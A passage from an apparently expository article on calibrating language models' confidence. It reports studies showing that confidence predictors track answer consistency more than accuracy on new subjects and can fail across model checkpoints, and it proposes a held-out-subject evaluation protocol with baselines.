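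Models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on science and medicine, and models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency more closely on every dataset. Yax and colleagues also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer the model's prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

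The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and in science and medicine they did so only on questions like those in the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to detect how concentrated their own probabilities are, which is possible for any question, and learn from the training labels which kinds of question they tend to get right.

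### Why consistent errors go unnoticed

Consistency is a useful guide because a capable model is usually right when it strongly prefers one answer. But training text contains false statements, and a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact. In the example above, the probabilities are equally concentrated whether the model prefers A or B, so a prediction based on consistency is the same in both cases. Only a label or some other information could show that B is wrong. Labels provide this information for the training questions and similar ones, but not for a new subject.

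Errors that a model repeats when asked again are probably common. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared two models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three more samples per question. One model repeated its mistake in all three samples for four of its nine wrong answers, and the other did so for two of its eight. These numbers are small, but they show that agreement between samples can't catch every error.

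The same problem may arise with questions about invented people. Like token probability, confidence based on consistency may be low for Niels Torv's birth year but high for where he studied, if the model nearly always answers "Copenhagen". GPT-4.1 mini's calibration on common misconceptions may have worsened after training for a similar reason, since its training targets came from agreement among answers, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this.

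The difference Yax and colleagues found is moderate. On held-out science and medicine, the predictions' correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than their correlation with accuracy, so they still contained useful information about accuracy. When the researchers moved the added output from the end of the network to the middle, the predictions still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, and similarity to the training questions no longer made much difference. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might learn something else.

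### When the model's knowledge changes

A correction may also stop working when developers update the model. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence methods on early pretraining checkpoints of three open models (Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B) and tested them on later checkpoints, which had learned more facts.

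A method can do well on an ordinary test without detecting any change between checkpoints. Early and late checkpoints mostly answer the same questions correctly, so reusing an early checkpoint's confidences for later ones gave an AUROC of about 0.83 on trivia. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a test limited to questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. Reused confidences have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions, because the right and wrong answers to each question get the same confidence.

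The table shows AUROC for Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy.

| Confidence method | All questions | Questions where correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence for later checkpoints, whatever the question | 0.549 | 0.735 |
| Agreement among the model's answers | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Training on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 |
| Training on the tested checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 |

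Agreement did about as well as training on the tested checkpoints across all questions, but clearly worse on the changed questions, where it was only slightly better than assuming that later checkpoints are more often right. For Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, training on earlier checkpoints did worse than that assumption, with an AUROC of 0.688 compared with 0.712.

Training one method on several checkpoints at once raised AUROC on the changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin on TriviaQA, but the two Olmo models gained little or nothing. Methods also transferred better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. With Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, a method trained 10% of the way through pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, while one trained on the finished model had an AUROC of 0.671 on the early checkpoint.

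Biomedical questions, a new subject, were harder, and even training on the tested checkpoints lost most of its advantage over training on earlier ones. The study also covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a correction would still work after post-training, which can change confidence much more than knowledge.

### A test on held-out subjects and unknown questions

A random split of questions would hide most of these failures, because every test question would have close relatives in the fitting data. Researchers should hold out whole subjects and whole types of unknown question. A split might look like this:

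| | Fitting the correction | Choosing its settings | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Physics, history | Geography | Medicine, law |
| Unknown questions | Invented people, rare facts | False premises | Invented drugs, events after the training cutoff |

The middle column is for decisions such as which checkpoint or layer to use. Making those decisions on the final test would partly fit the correction to it. The test then has five steps:

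1. Fit the correction, choose its settings and make no further changes.
2. Run the final test with and without the correction, using the same answers where possible. Include a matched known question for each unknown one, such as a question about a real drug for each invented drug.
3. Report average confidence, accuracy and Brier score separately for each subject and each type of unknown question. Add AUROC wherever there are both right and wrong answers.
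4. Sample several answers to each question, and report average confidence separately for questions on which the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.
5. Exchange the groups and repeat, so that each subject and type of unknown question is in the final test at least once.

Testing requires several new subjects, because a thousand medical questions are still only one example of a new subject. Researchers should resample whole subjects as well as individual questions to estimate the uncertainty of the overall result. They should also check how similar the held-out questions are to the fitting data. Yax and colleagues, for example, held out easy multiplication, but it was not very unfamiliar.

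The results need to be compared with simple baselines: a constant confidence equal to accuracy on the fitting questions, a constant equal to accuracy on the test questions, a predictor that sees only the question's text, and agreement among the model's answers. If a trained method performs only as well as agreement, it may still be worth using because it takes less compute, but it probably won't catch errors that agreement misses.

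The matched questions show whether a correction has merely lowered confidence everywhere. Suppose it reduces average confidence from 60% to 20% for invented drugs, where every answer is wrong, and from 90% to 50% for real drugs, where the model is right 90% of the time. The model is now less overconfident about the invented drugs, but it is underconfident by 40 points about the real ones. A better correction would lower confidence for the invented drugs and leave it close to 90% for the real ones.

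Developers should repeat the test after each model update and look separately at questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. If confidence doesn't rise for the newly correct answers and fall for the newly wrong ones, the correction needs refitting, even if its overall scores are as good as before.
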